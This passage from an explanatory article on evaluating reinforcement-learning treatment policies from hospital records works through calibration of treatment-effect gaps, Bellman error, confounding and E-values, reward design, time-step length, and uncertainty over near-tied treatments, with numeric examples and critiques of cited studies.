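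Recalibration can change who gets a scarce drug even when it doesn't change which treatment is better for each patient. Suppose one patient's scores are 0.90 with the drug and 0.80 without it, and another's are 0.52 and 0.40. The second patient has the larger gap, 0.12 against 0.10, and so the stronger claim to the drug. If the correct calibration map squares each score, the gaps become 0.17 for the first patient and 0.11 for the second, which gives the first patient the stronger claim.

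### Small Bellman error, large value error

Developers often judge a set of action values by its Bellman error, the difference between a score and the average Bellman target for that same patient state and treatment. This is a stricter test than Bellman calibration, because errors for different patients can't cancel. But it is still a poor guide to the *value error*, the difference between the score and the true action value. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how the two are related:

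Bellman error now = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

If the present score and the next one are both too high, their errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ at 0.99, scores that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of only 1. Scores that are randomly too high or too low by 1 have the same average Bellman error, although they are 100 times more accurate. At this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

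Small errors can distort a comparison between treatments if they differ between the paths patients take after each one. Suppose a stay lasts 80 hours, and each hourly score is 0.001 above its target after treatment A and 0.001 below it after treatment B. Discounted at 0.99 per hour, these errors add up to make A's value about 0.055 too high and B's about 0.055 too low. The gap between A and B is then wrong by about 0.11, more than twice the five-point advantage in the earlier example.

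When records are missing, the Bellman error in the data can be zero even though the action values are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two steps in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The data contain only the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that scores the first step at 99 and the second at 100 has zero Bellman error in the data. Any other pair of numbers in the same ratio fits equally well. The same can happen whenever the continuation policy gives patients a treatment that the records do not cover.

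The team tested this with two methods on five simulated robots. One method minimized the Bellman error directly, and the other, fitted Q evaluation, held the target fixed during each round of regression. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were wrong by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q evaluation had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were wrong by only 10%. It was more accurate on every dataset that came from a different policy than the one being evaluated, which is the usual situation in medicine.

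Fujimoto and colleagues found that when the data came from the policy being evaluated, the Bellman error closely tracked the value error among value functions trained by the same method. Even then, it could not be used to rank different methods by accuracy.

### Calibrating the gap between treatments

One way to catch the reversed ranking is to draw a separate curve for each treatment. In the table with two patient types, every score for A is 0.1 too high and every score for B is 0.1 too low, so correcting the two treatments separately gives the right answer for everyone. But this can fail as well, even in a randomized trial. Here are four equally common types of patient:

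| Type | Score with A | True survival with A | Score with B | True survival with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated. Under either treatment, patients with a score of 0.6 have an average survival of 0.6, and those with a score of 0.5 have an average survival of 0.5. But the model scores A higher for type 1 and B higher for type 3, and both rankings are wrong.

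Checking the gap itself reveals the problem. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) calls a predicted treatment effect calibrated if the average true gap is δ among all patients with a predicted gap of δ. In the table, the patients with a predicted gap of 0.1 in favour of A have a true gap of 0.1 in favour of B.

Each patient's true gap is unobservable, so the check uses a substitute. In a trial that assigns half the patients to each treatment, a patient who survives on A can count as 2, a patient who survives on B as −2, and a patient who dies as 0. If 75% of patients survive on A and 70% on B, the average is 0.5 × 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.70 × 2 = 0.05, which is the true gap. Averaging these numbers among patients with similar predicted gaps shows whether the predictions are right. Adding a model of outcomes, in the same doubly robust way as for Bellman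 targets, makes the averages less noisy.

Random noise in small samples also makes the observed gaps differ from the predicted ones, even when the predictions are perfect. In one of Xu and Yadlowsky's simulations, the true calibration error was zero, but the simplest estimate of its square averaged 0.22 with 500 people and 0.05 with 4,000. Their corrected estimate averaged close to zero in both cases.

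*Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) corrects the gaps themselves. The method computes a doubly robust substitute for each patient's gap in fresh data, then fits an isotonic curve that converts predicted gaps into corrected ones. Unlike an increasing map of the scores, this correction can change the recommendation, because it can turn a positive gap negative. In the first table of this section, the predicted advantage of A is 0.1 for type 1 and −0.1 for type 2, while the true figures are −0.1 and −0.3. An increasing curve can map both predictions exactly to the true figures, so that B is correctly recommended for both types.

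In the table with four types, the true gaps decrease as the predicted gaps increase. An isotonic curve can't decrease, so it gives every patient the average gap, which is zero. This removes the wrong recommendations but doesn't show which treatment is better for each patient.

A calibrated gap can therefore be useless for telling patients apart. Van der Laan and colleagues split the mean squared error of a predicted gap into calibration error and *distortion*, which is the variance of the true gaps among patients with the same prediction. In the earlier blood-test example, A's advantage was 0.35 for half the patients and −0.25 for the other half. A model that predicts 0.05 for everyone has no calibration error and a distortion of 0.3² = 0.09.

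Even so, if the predicted gaps are perfectly calibrated, choosing each patient's treatment by the sign of the gap does at least as well on average as giving everyone the same treatment. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this, since choosing by them in the first table saved 60% of patients when giving everyone B would have saved 65%.

The correction needs a lot of data. According to the paper's theory, the typical calibration error shrinks with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving the error takes eight times as many patients. In a randomized trial, where the chance of receiving each treatment is known, this rate holds even if the outcome model is wrong. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 people, the method greatly improved the predictions of random forests and boosted trees but made little difference to simpler regression models that were already well calibrated.

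Sadatsafavi and colleagues test calibration without bins in trials with two possible outcomes, such as survival and death. They sort patients by predicted gap and keep a running total of the differences between observed and predicted effects. If the predictions are calibrated, the total behaves like a random walk around zero. A steady drift away from zero indicates a systematic error, and random-walk theory gives the probability of such a drift arising by chance.

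Xu and Yadlowsky object to testing for perfect calibration before putting a model into use, because a bad model can pass in a study with too few patients to reveal its errors. They recommend choosing the largest error that would be acceptable in practice and testing whether the data rule out a larger one. This is more useful to a doctor comparing two treatments, because an estimated difference of five points can't support a choice between them if the estimate may be off by ten.

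These methods handle one decision at a time, and they are reliable on ordinary hospital records only if no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome. Van der Laan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that predicts the same outcome for every patient on a given treatment, namely that group's average. In the earlier example of a drug for severely ill patients, the model would predict 54% survival with the drug and 81% without it. Each figure is calibrated among the patients who received the corresponding treatment. Judging by the difference, the drug would appear to lower survival by about 27 points, but giving it to everyone would raise survival by 5 points compared with giving it to no one.

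## Confounding, rewards and time steps

In the last example, an analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct the misleading result by comparing patients who were equally ill. If the records don't include severity, no learning method can make that comparison.

### When a value gap is causal

The gap between two action values equals the average effect of choosing one treatment over the other if three assumptions hold, both for the present decision and for every later one that affects the scores:

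- *Consistency*: a patient who received treatment A had the outcome that A, as the analysts define it, would produce for that patient. This fails if one label covers treatments with different effects, or if one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome.
- *Support*: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison, and each treatment that the continuation policy would choose later.
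- *No unmeasured confounding*: among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how they would fare under each treatment. Statisticians call this sequential ignorability.

Analysts can partly check the first two. In the sepsis systems, for instance, the highest dose level has no upper limit, so one score may cover doses with quite different effects. Analysts cannot verify the third from the data.

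In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues consider this assumption almost always false for ordinary records. Doctors act on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, and little of that reaches the database. Emergency patients often arrive with no earlier record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay antibiotics by delaying the recognition of sepsis, and can also make death more likely.

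Confounding at a later decision can bias the comparison of treatments at an earlier one. In the example of treatments A and B, suppose half the patients who don't improve on A are severely ill in a way that isn't recorded. Rescue therapy raises survival from 15% to 45% in this half and from 45% to 75% in the other, so the average values are still 0.60 with rescue therapy and 0.30 without. If doctors give it to 90% of the severe half and 10% of the rest, recorded survival is 48% with rescue therapy and 42% without. Backward Q-learning then scores A at 0.69, below B's 0.70, even if the choice between A and B was unconfounded.

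### A hidden difference in severity

An example with a single decision shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and the records again don't show which ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones, and the drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points.

| Patients | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
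|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| 500 mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 385 (77%) |

The analyst sees only the bottom row and learns action values of 0.58 with the drug and 0.77 without it. The difference is −0.19, while the true effect is +0.05.

More patients would make the wrong answer look more certain. The standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points with 1,000 patients and 0.29 points with 100,000, where the 95% interval runs from about −0.196 to −0.184. Safeguards against thin data don't help either, because both treatments have plenty of support. Gutman and colleagues note more generally that this kind of uncertainty does not shrink with sample size but may shrink if someone measures the missing factor.

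### How much confounding would change the answer

Without any limit on confounding, we can learn very little from the data. Each of the 500 patients who went without the drug might have lived or died on it, and each of the 500 who took it might have lived or died without it, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.60 to +0.41. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit, works out the range of possible answers, then repeats this with looser limits.

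A common limit, which *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to long series of decisions, concerns the odds of treatment. It assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide a patient's odds of receiving a treatment by at most Γ, compared with the average odds for patients with the same record. In the example, the average odds of getting the drug are 1 to 1 and a severe patient's are 4 to 1, so the true Γ is 4. Applied to the bottom row of the table, the method gives these ranges:

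| Assumed Γ | Possible gap between drug and no drug |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | −0.19 |
| 1.5 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.39 to +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.49 to +0.26 |

The finding that the drug lowers survival holds only while Γ is below about 1.83. Statisticians call this threshold the *design sensitivity*. It is a useful warning, but someone still has to judge whether hidden factors could plausibly be that strong, and Namkoong's team suggests asking the doctors who made the decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) objects that the assumed strength can be impossible to verify from observational data, so the resulting ranges may mislead.

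Papers also define Γ differently. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of treatment for two patients who have the same record but differ in the hidden factor. For a severe and a mild patient, the ratio of those odds is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16, although the confounding is the same.

Small biases grow quickly when they recur at each decision. In an example from Namkoong's team, a treatment has no effect, and half the patients will do well with or without it. Suppose doctors sense which patients these are and, at each decision, treat 59% of them and 41% of the others, which makes Γ equal to 2 on the team's definition. With one decision, 59% of treated patients do well, compared with 41% of untreated ones. With five decisions, the figures are 85% for patients treated every time and 15% for patients never treated. With ten, they are 97% and 3%. The true figure is 50% in every case, and even unlimited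 data would not correct the estimates.

Treatments are easier to compare if hidden factors affect only one decision. The team simulated sepsis care in which unrecorded illnesses influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival. Staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The team compared two policies that differ only in whether they start antibiotics. Their method could still show that antibiotics were better with Γ up to 5.6, above the value of 5 used to generate the data. A simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. The result depends on every later decision being unconfounded, which is hard to defend for decisions like the hourly adjustments in the ECMO study. They also found estimation difficult beyond about ten decisions.

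*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) builds the limit into fitted Q iteration. Each Bellman target becomes the lowest value compatible with the chosen Γ, so the final scores are worst cases. These scores protect against overestimating a policy, but they can still rank two treatments wrongly. In the severity example, with Γ at its true value of 4, worst-case survival is 36% with the drug and 48% without it, so the drug again ranks second even though it is the better treatment. A range for the gap between two treatments has to combine the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, as the table above does.

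### What an E-value covers

The *E-value* reduces the question to one number. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away an observed association. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √[ RR × (RR − 1) ]

In the example, 42% of patients die with the drug and 23% without it, a risk ratio of 1.83, so the E-value is about 3.1. Severe patients make up 80% of those who received the drug and 20% of those who did not, a ratio of 4. Among patients on the drug, severe patients are 5 times as likely to die as mild ones. Both ratios exceed the E-value. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) gives a formula showing that a factor this strong can distort the risk ratio by up to 4 ×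 5 ÷ (4 + 5 − 1) = 2.5. The true ratio could therefore be as low as 1.83 ÷ 2.5 = 0.73, and it is actually 0.86. The formula holds for any kind of hidden factor, or for several together.

A high E-value is reassuring only about confounding, not about measurement error, biased selection of patients, missing data or selective reporting. The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Counting survival instead of death gives an E-value of 2.0 for the same 1,000 patients. VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. They set no threshold for a good E-value and suggest comparing an E-value with those that known factors would produce if the analysis had left them out.

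### An improvement that disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off part of the brain's blood supply. The data came from a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covered 44,894 of them, admitted from April 2018 onwards. Doctors made two decisions, one soon after admission and one at discharge. Each was a choice among six combinations of anticlotting drugs with or without a statin, which lowers cholesterol.

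The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was minus one sixth of this score, with 0.3 deducted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Another version also deducted 0.2 if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours of the stroke.

Rhee then removed prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's Rankin score from recorded features other than treatment, and the new reward was based on how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. The estimates below come from fitted Q evaluation and give the learned policy's value minus the clinicians'.

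| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome, ordinary penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

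When the outcome was disability after one year, an estimate fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Even the +0.0101 amounts to only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee takes 1 point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

The study tested five families of methods (CQL, BCQ, IQL, imitation of clinicians, and a sequence model called Decision Transformer) and 14 rewards, but not every combination. It compared the five families using one common reward and an earlier version of the cohort, and found no evidence that any improved on clinicians. Rhee tried the rewards with prognosis removed on only one version of CQL.

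Across about 450 training runs, direct Q estimates of the improvement were 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q evaluation. Some of these ratios may be large because the fitted Q evaluation estimate was close to zero. A rough extrapolation by Rhee, using about the largest ratio, would shrink published improvements of 0.10 to 0.32 to between 0.001 and 0.003. That ratio comes from direct Q estimates and may not apply to the published papers at all, because Rhee's summary lists their methods as importance sampling and matching.

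### Whether this is a new kind of confounding

A patient's final disability partly reflects how ill they were at the start, so a policy can look good because of its patients' prognosis rather than their treatment. Rhee calls this problem *reward-embedded confounding* and argues that it differs from ordinary confounding because the bias enters through the reward.

Prognosis in the reward does no harm by itself, however. A patient's starting condition is the same whichever treatment comes next, so subtracting a prognosis based on it lowers both action values equally. If the state contains all the features behind the prognosis and the value estimates are accurate, no gap changes. The hidden-severity example shows when the subtraction does matter:

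| Where severity is recorded | Gap with survival as the reward | Gap after subtracting prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| In the state | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| In the prognosis model but not in the state | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Nowhere | −0.19 | −0.19 |

In the middle row, severity is an ordinary confounder missing from the state. Subtracting prognosis removes most of the error but also about a third of the true benefit, because the predicted outcomes already include the drug's effect on the patients who usually get it. Adding severity to the state would give the right answer.

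The stroke study probably falls at least partly into this middle case. Its prognosis model used 743 features, while its state included only 421. The value estimates may also have fitted severity poorly. As a check, Rhee estimated the effect of statins with separate outcome models for patients who did and did not receive them. Subtracting prognosis cut that estimate by 75%, although the outcome models already used nearly all the same features, which suggests that the models had not fully adjusted for those features. Inconsistent figures also weaken the check. The unadjusted benefit is 0.0355 on the reward scale, or about 0.21 Rankin points, in one appendix and 0.006 points in another, for the same 44,974 patients.

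Besides adjusting for prognosis, the adjusted rewards drop the deduction for death and the bonus for good recovery, and the policy appears to have been different for each reward. Some of the fall could also come from subtracting real treatment benefit. Rhee estimates that the adjustment absorbs at most 27% of a treatment's effect, which would not explain the whole fall. But Rhee removed disability at discharge and length of stay, among other variables, when building the state, and the paper describes no such removal for the prognosis model. If those variables stayed in, the model's predictions would already reflect early effects of treatment, and subtracting the predictions would remove more real benefit than the 27% estimate allows for.

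Rhee also argues that E-values must miss this kind of bias, because the +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37 and still disappeared. But that E-value comes from an unusual calculation, which divides the estimate by its standard error and uses the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. It therefore grows as the estimate becomes more precise. Treating all 15 training runs as independent would raise it to 302. VanderWeele and Ding stress that an E-value can't be made arbitrarily large by adding data, and for continuous outcomes they divide the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. With a difference of 0.06 Rankin points and a standard deviation of 1.7, their conversion gives an E-value of about 1.2. A conventional E-value would therefore have shown that a very weak confounder could have produced the apparent improvement.

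### The six-step checklist

Rhee turns the experience into six checks for anyone who claims that a learned policy improves on clinicians.

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| Report fitted Q evaluation, and do not rely on a direct Q estimate at least twice as large | Direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large |
| Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10% of patients | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
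| Calculate an E-value | 18.37 by Rhee's method |
| Remove prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation | The improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero |
| Compare with methods other than reinforcement learning | A small benefit from statins remained, with no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes |
| Check whether subgroup results are stable | A larger effect in severe strokes persisted, but differences between hospitals did not |

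These are sensible questions, though the third needs the standard formula. The fourth is more informative if the analysts also add the missing prognostic features to the state, which tests for the confounding directly. Rhee derived the list from this one registry and says it still needs testing elsewhere.

The registry is also an unusual test of reinforcement learning because the task was close to a single decision. Of the 421 features, 414 were practically the same at both decisions. Of the other seven, six recorded treatments and one was a stroke severity score at 24 hours, which was missing for about 80% of patients. Doctors at these specialist hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve. Three-month disability is also a weak measure of drugs meant mainly to prevent another stroke. The study can't rule out improvements smaller than about 0.04 Rankin points.

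### Reward weights and patient preferences

Even without confounding, the choice of reward can decide a ranking, as in the tuberculosis example. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, in *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, consider schizophrenia, where patients may disagree about how much symptom relief they would give up to function better in daily life. The researchers combine the two goals as

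reward = (1 − δ) × symptom score + δ × functioning score

where higher scores are better and δ is between 0 and 1. They calculate the action values for every δ at once, then report the range of δ in which each treatment ranks first. Here are the results for four treatments with numbers from one of their illustrations:

| Treatment | Symptom score | Functioning score | Ranks first when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
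| W | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

A doctor can explain this to a patient without mentioning δ. Treatment X is the best choice for someone who would give up at least 0.75 points of symptom relief, but no more than 3, to gain one point of functioning. Treatment Z is worse than X on both scores, so nobody needs to consider it.

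At the last decision, each action value is a straight line in δ. At earlier decisions, the lines bend wherever the best later treatment changes. For a trial-sized dataset of 1,290 patients with three treatments and three decisions, there could in theory be about 15 million bends, but Lizotte and colleagues found about 3,000, and the calculation took under seven seconds. The scores are calculated as if the patient will keep the same priorities at later decisions, which may not be true of someone whose symptoms have changed.

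*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns the reward from comparisons between patients' courses of illness, based on written clinical accounts, so analysts don't have to make up point values. This could reintroduce confounding by severity, though, if the accounts favour patients who did well because they were less ill to begin with.

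### How the length of a time step changes the scores

Most sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found that a sepsis system was sensitive to the step length, the reward, whether the state included past treatments, the network's design and the random seed.

Long time steps can introduce confounding even when the hospital recorded the relevant data. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal until noon, drops at one o'clock, and recovers after a vasopressor at two. With four-hour steps starting at noon, the state before treatment shows normal pressure, so the drop that prompted the drug is missing from the comparison. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (2018) gives a general argument that grouping irregular measurements this way can lead to harmful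 decisions because it discards their exact values and times.

Step length also changes what a score measures. With one-hour steps, the scores compare one hour of each treatment, followed by the same later care. With four-hour steps, they compare four hours. If each hour's delay in starting a needed drug lowers survival by half a percentage point, the gap between the scores for starting and waiting is 0.005 with one-hour steps and 0.02 with four-hour steps. A chance error of 0.01 could reverse the smaller gap but not the larger one.

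The discount factor also needs adjusting when the time step changes. Suppose one treatment leads to 90% survival with discharge after 72 hours, another leads to 80% with discharge after 48 hours, and the reward for survival comes at discharge. With a discount of 0.99 per four-hour step, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.71. With 0.99 per one-hour step, they score 0.44 and 0.49, so the treatment that saves fewer patients ranks first. A discount of about 0.9975 per hour would keep the original order. Rewards earned during a stay raise a similar problem, which the MedGym simulator handles by defining its organ-failure reward per unit of time and adding it up over each interval, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

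Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They scaled the fluid doses to the length of the step, trained policies with BCQ, and converted each policy's doses so that they could test it on records cut into any of the four lengths. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the tests, so the results are estimated survival percentages. The clinicians' figure was 94.1. These are the results for policies that used a fixed model of clinicians' choices:

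| Policy's time step | Tested on 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The four-hour policy ranks first on one-hour records and last on two-hour records. Its score of 97.6 comes from an effective sample of only about 26 patients, and most of the intervals overlap. When BCQ instead learned its model of clinicians' choices during training, eight-hour policies scored highest on three of the four sets of records, but with effective samples of 2 to 19 patients.

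Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is modest. In training, they used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for every step length, so a reward 80 hours away kept 45% of its value with one-hour steps and 90% with eight-hour steps. The policies therefore differed in how much they valued early discharge as well as in how often they could change a dose. Tests on longer steps also can't measure the benefit of reacting quickly, because the records no longer contain the patient's condition between steps, and the researchers had to assume that the policy would repeat its first dose until the next step.

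## Near-ties, uncertainty and withholding a recommendation

In the comparison of time steps, most of the policies' intervals overlapped, but overlapping intervals don't show that two options are equally good. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs an interval for the difference between their scores. The width of that interval depends on whether the errors in the two scores are correlated.

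### The uncertainty of a gap

Suppose A scores 0.02 more than B, with a standard error of 0.03 for A's score and 0.04 for B's. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.03² + 0.04² − 2 × ρ × 0.03 × 0.04)

If the errors in the two estimated values are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.05 and its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.024 and the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. If the estimated gap stayed at 0.02, the interval would exclude zero only with about 24 times as many similar patients for independent errors, or about 6 times as many for correlated errors.

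Separate intervals for each treatment mislead because they ignore the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose A scores 0.80 (interval 0.74 to 0.86), B scores 0.74 (0.66 to 0.82), and the estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap, 0.01 to 0.11, excludes zero.

When one model scores both treatments, its errors tend to be correlated. Gutman and colleagues note that this shared noise can make the estimated gap between the treatments more precise. But such a model may also give the treatment too little weight and pull the gap towards zero, so a real difference can look like a near-tie. Separate models for the two treatments avoid this bias, but they can add noise, especially when one group is much smaller than the other.

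Even when the interval includes zero, a doctor who must choose now and cares only about the scored outcome should choose A. A has about a 66% chance of being better if the errors are independent, and about an 80% chance if their correlation is 0.8. Both figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and that nothing else is known about the treatments. The uncertainty matters more when the doctor has other reasons to prefer B, such as fewer side effects.

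### Bootstraps and ensembles

Analysts can estimate the uncertainty of a gap with a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many patients as the records contain, at random and with replacement, keeping each patient's stay together.
2. Repeat the whole learning procedure on this sample, including the regressions for later decisions.
3. Record the gap between the two treatments for the patient of interest.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

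Training an ensemble of a few networks takes less computation. The spread of their estimates reflects randomness in training, but not chance in which patients entered the records, unless each network is also trained on its own sample of patients.

In both methods, the analyst should compute the gap within each model before looking at the spread. Here are five made-up networks with two possible sets of scores for B:

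| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| B, case 1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| B, case 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

B has the same average and spread in both cases. In case 1, every network values A 0.02 higher than B. In case 2, A's value minus B's ranges from −0.08 to 0.12 across the five networks, and two of them give B the higher value.

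A rule that assesses each treatment separately can't distinguish these cases. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, score each treatment with five networks and divide the standard deviation of those scores by their average. Their system asks an expert when the largest of these ratios exceeds about 0.2. In the table, the ratio is about 0.05 in both cases, so the system would not ask. Adding a constant to every return also changes the ratio, and one very uncertain treatment can trigger a question even if nobody would consider using it.

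On simulated patients, the system requested help at 13.1% of steps, compared with 15.5% for a standard Q-network, and both passed every safety check. These results do not show that the system requested help for the right patients.

Agreement within an ensemble is also no evidence against errors that all its members share, such as those from hidden severity. Suppose each network's estimated gap has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.04 and an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimates will differ from each other by only about 0.01 but will typically be wrong by about 0.04, and adding networks won't reduce the shared error.

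### Why taking a maximum breaks standard intervals

The Bellman target for an earlier decision contains the largest score at the next one. For two later treatments, that largest score can be written as

max(Q₁, Q₂) = Q₂ + max(Q₁ − Q₂, 0)

The last term has a kink where the two treatments tie. Far from the kink, the same treatment has the higher estimated value in almost every sample, and standard intervals work. At the kink, an error that favours treatment 1 raises the last term, while an error that favours treatment 2 leaves it at zero. The estimates are so lopsided and too high on average, like the highest score in the earlier example of ten equal treatments. Yazzourh and Moodie warn that near-ties can make standard bootstraps invalid for this reason.

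With ten tied treatments and independent errors, an ordinary 95% interval around the highest score contains the true value only about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). More data doesn't fix this, because the bias in the highest score and its standard error shrink at the same rate. A standard bootstrap doesn't reveal the problem either. One of the tied treatments will look better in the original records by chance, and resampling from those records reproduces that lead as if it were a real difference.

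Yazzourh and Moodie cite earlier methods that deal with this instability by shrinking small gaps or setting them to zero. Their own method keeps all the treatments with nearly equal scores.

### Near-equivalent Q-learning

Their rule keeps a treatment if its score meets the condition

Q(a) ≥ Q_max − ε × |Q_max|

where Q_max is the highest score and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose three treatments have survival rates of 80%, 78% and 74%, and ε is 0.05. The number of treatments that stay depends on how the analysts score survival:

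| Reward | Scores | Lowest score allowed | Treatments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for survival, 0 for death | 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 100 for survival, −100 for death | 60, 56, 48 | 57 | 1 |
| 0 for survival, −1 for death | −0.20, −0.22, −0.26 | −0.21 | 1 |
| 2 for survival, 1 for death | 1.80, 1.78, 1.74 | 1.71 | 3 |

A fixed tolerance, such as three survivors per 100 patients, avoids this problem as long as the analysts convert it to the scale of the scores. Yazzourh and Moodie use a fixed tolerance in a simulation with one decision and two treatments. When the model ranked the wrong treatment first, the gap between the two scores was usually within the tolerance, so the better treatment stayed on the patient's list.

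Three acceptable treatments at each of six decisions would give 729 sequences, so Yazzourh and Moodie apply the rule only to the scores for the last decision. One series of regressions then assumes that patients get the best last treatment, another assumes they get the next acceptable one, and so on. Each series recommends its own best treatment at earlier decisions, but the method doesn't check directly that those treatments are within ε of the best.

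They tested it on a simulation of chemotherapy with a choice of 11 doses each month for six months, training on 500 patients and testing on 5,000. The near-equivalent policies gave almost the same combination of tumour size and toxicity as the best policy, even with the tolerance ε at 0.9. They conclude that many strategies are about equally good in this simulation. But if a tolerance that large changes almost nothing, the method may not be exploring very different strategies. They also acknowledge that the simulation is simple, with only two measurements per patient.

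Yazzourh and Moodie suggest several ways to choose ε, including by clinical judgement, by the typical estimation error, and by the share of patients who should receive more than one option. The last method fixes how often doctors see a list of treatments, even if the treatments on it differ by an amount that matters.

### Small losses that add up

A 5% tolerance at each decision can cost far more than 5% overall. If a doctor picks the worst allowed treatment at four decisions in a row, the patient may keep only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the best achievable value. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prevent this by scoring each treatment as if doctors will always choose the worst option on every later list. A treatment stays on the list if

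Q_worst(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where ζ is the tolerance. With a best value of 0.80 and ζ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.76. A treatment worth 0.78 with the best later care drops out if the worst allowed later choices would reduce it to 0.75.

This rule guarantees that the total loss from any state is at most ζ, whichever listed treatments doctors choose. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that patients never return to an earlier state. Intensive care patients can do so, but adding time to the state would prevent this. Without these conditions, there may be no list that meets the rule.

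Tang and colleagues prefer a proportional tolerance because the same loss has a larger relative effect on a sicker patient. Losing five percentage points is minor when survival is 90%, but it halves survival when only 10% would live. The argument looks different if we count deaths, because a 5% tolerance lets survival fall from 95% to about 90%, which nearly doubles the number of deaths.

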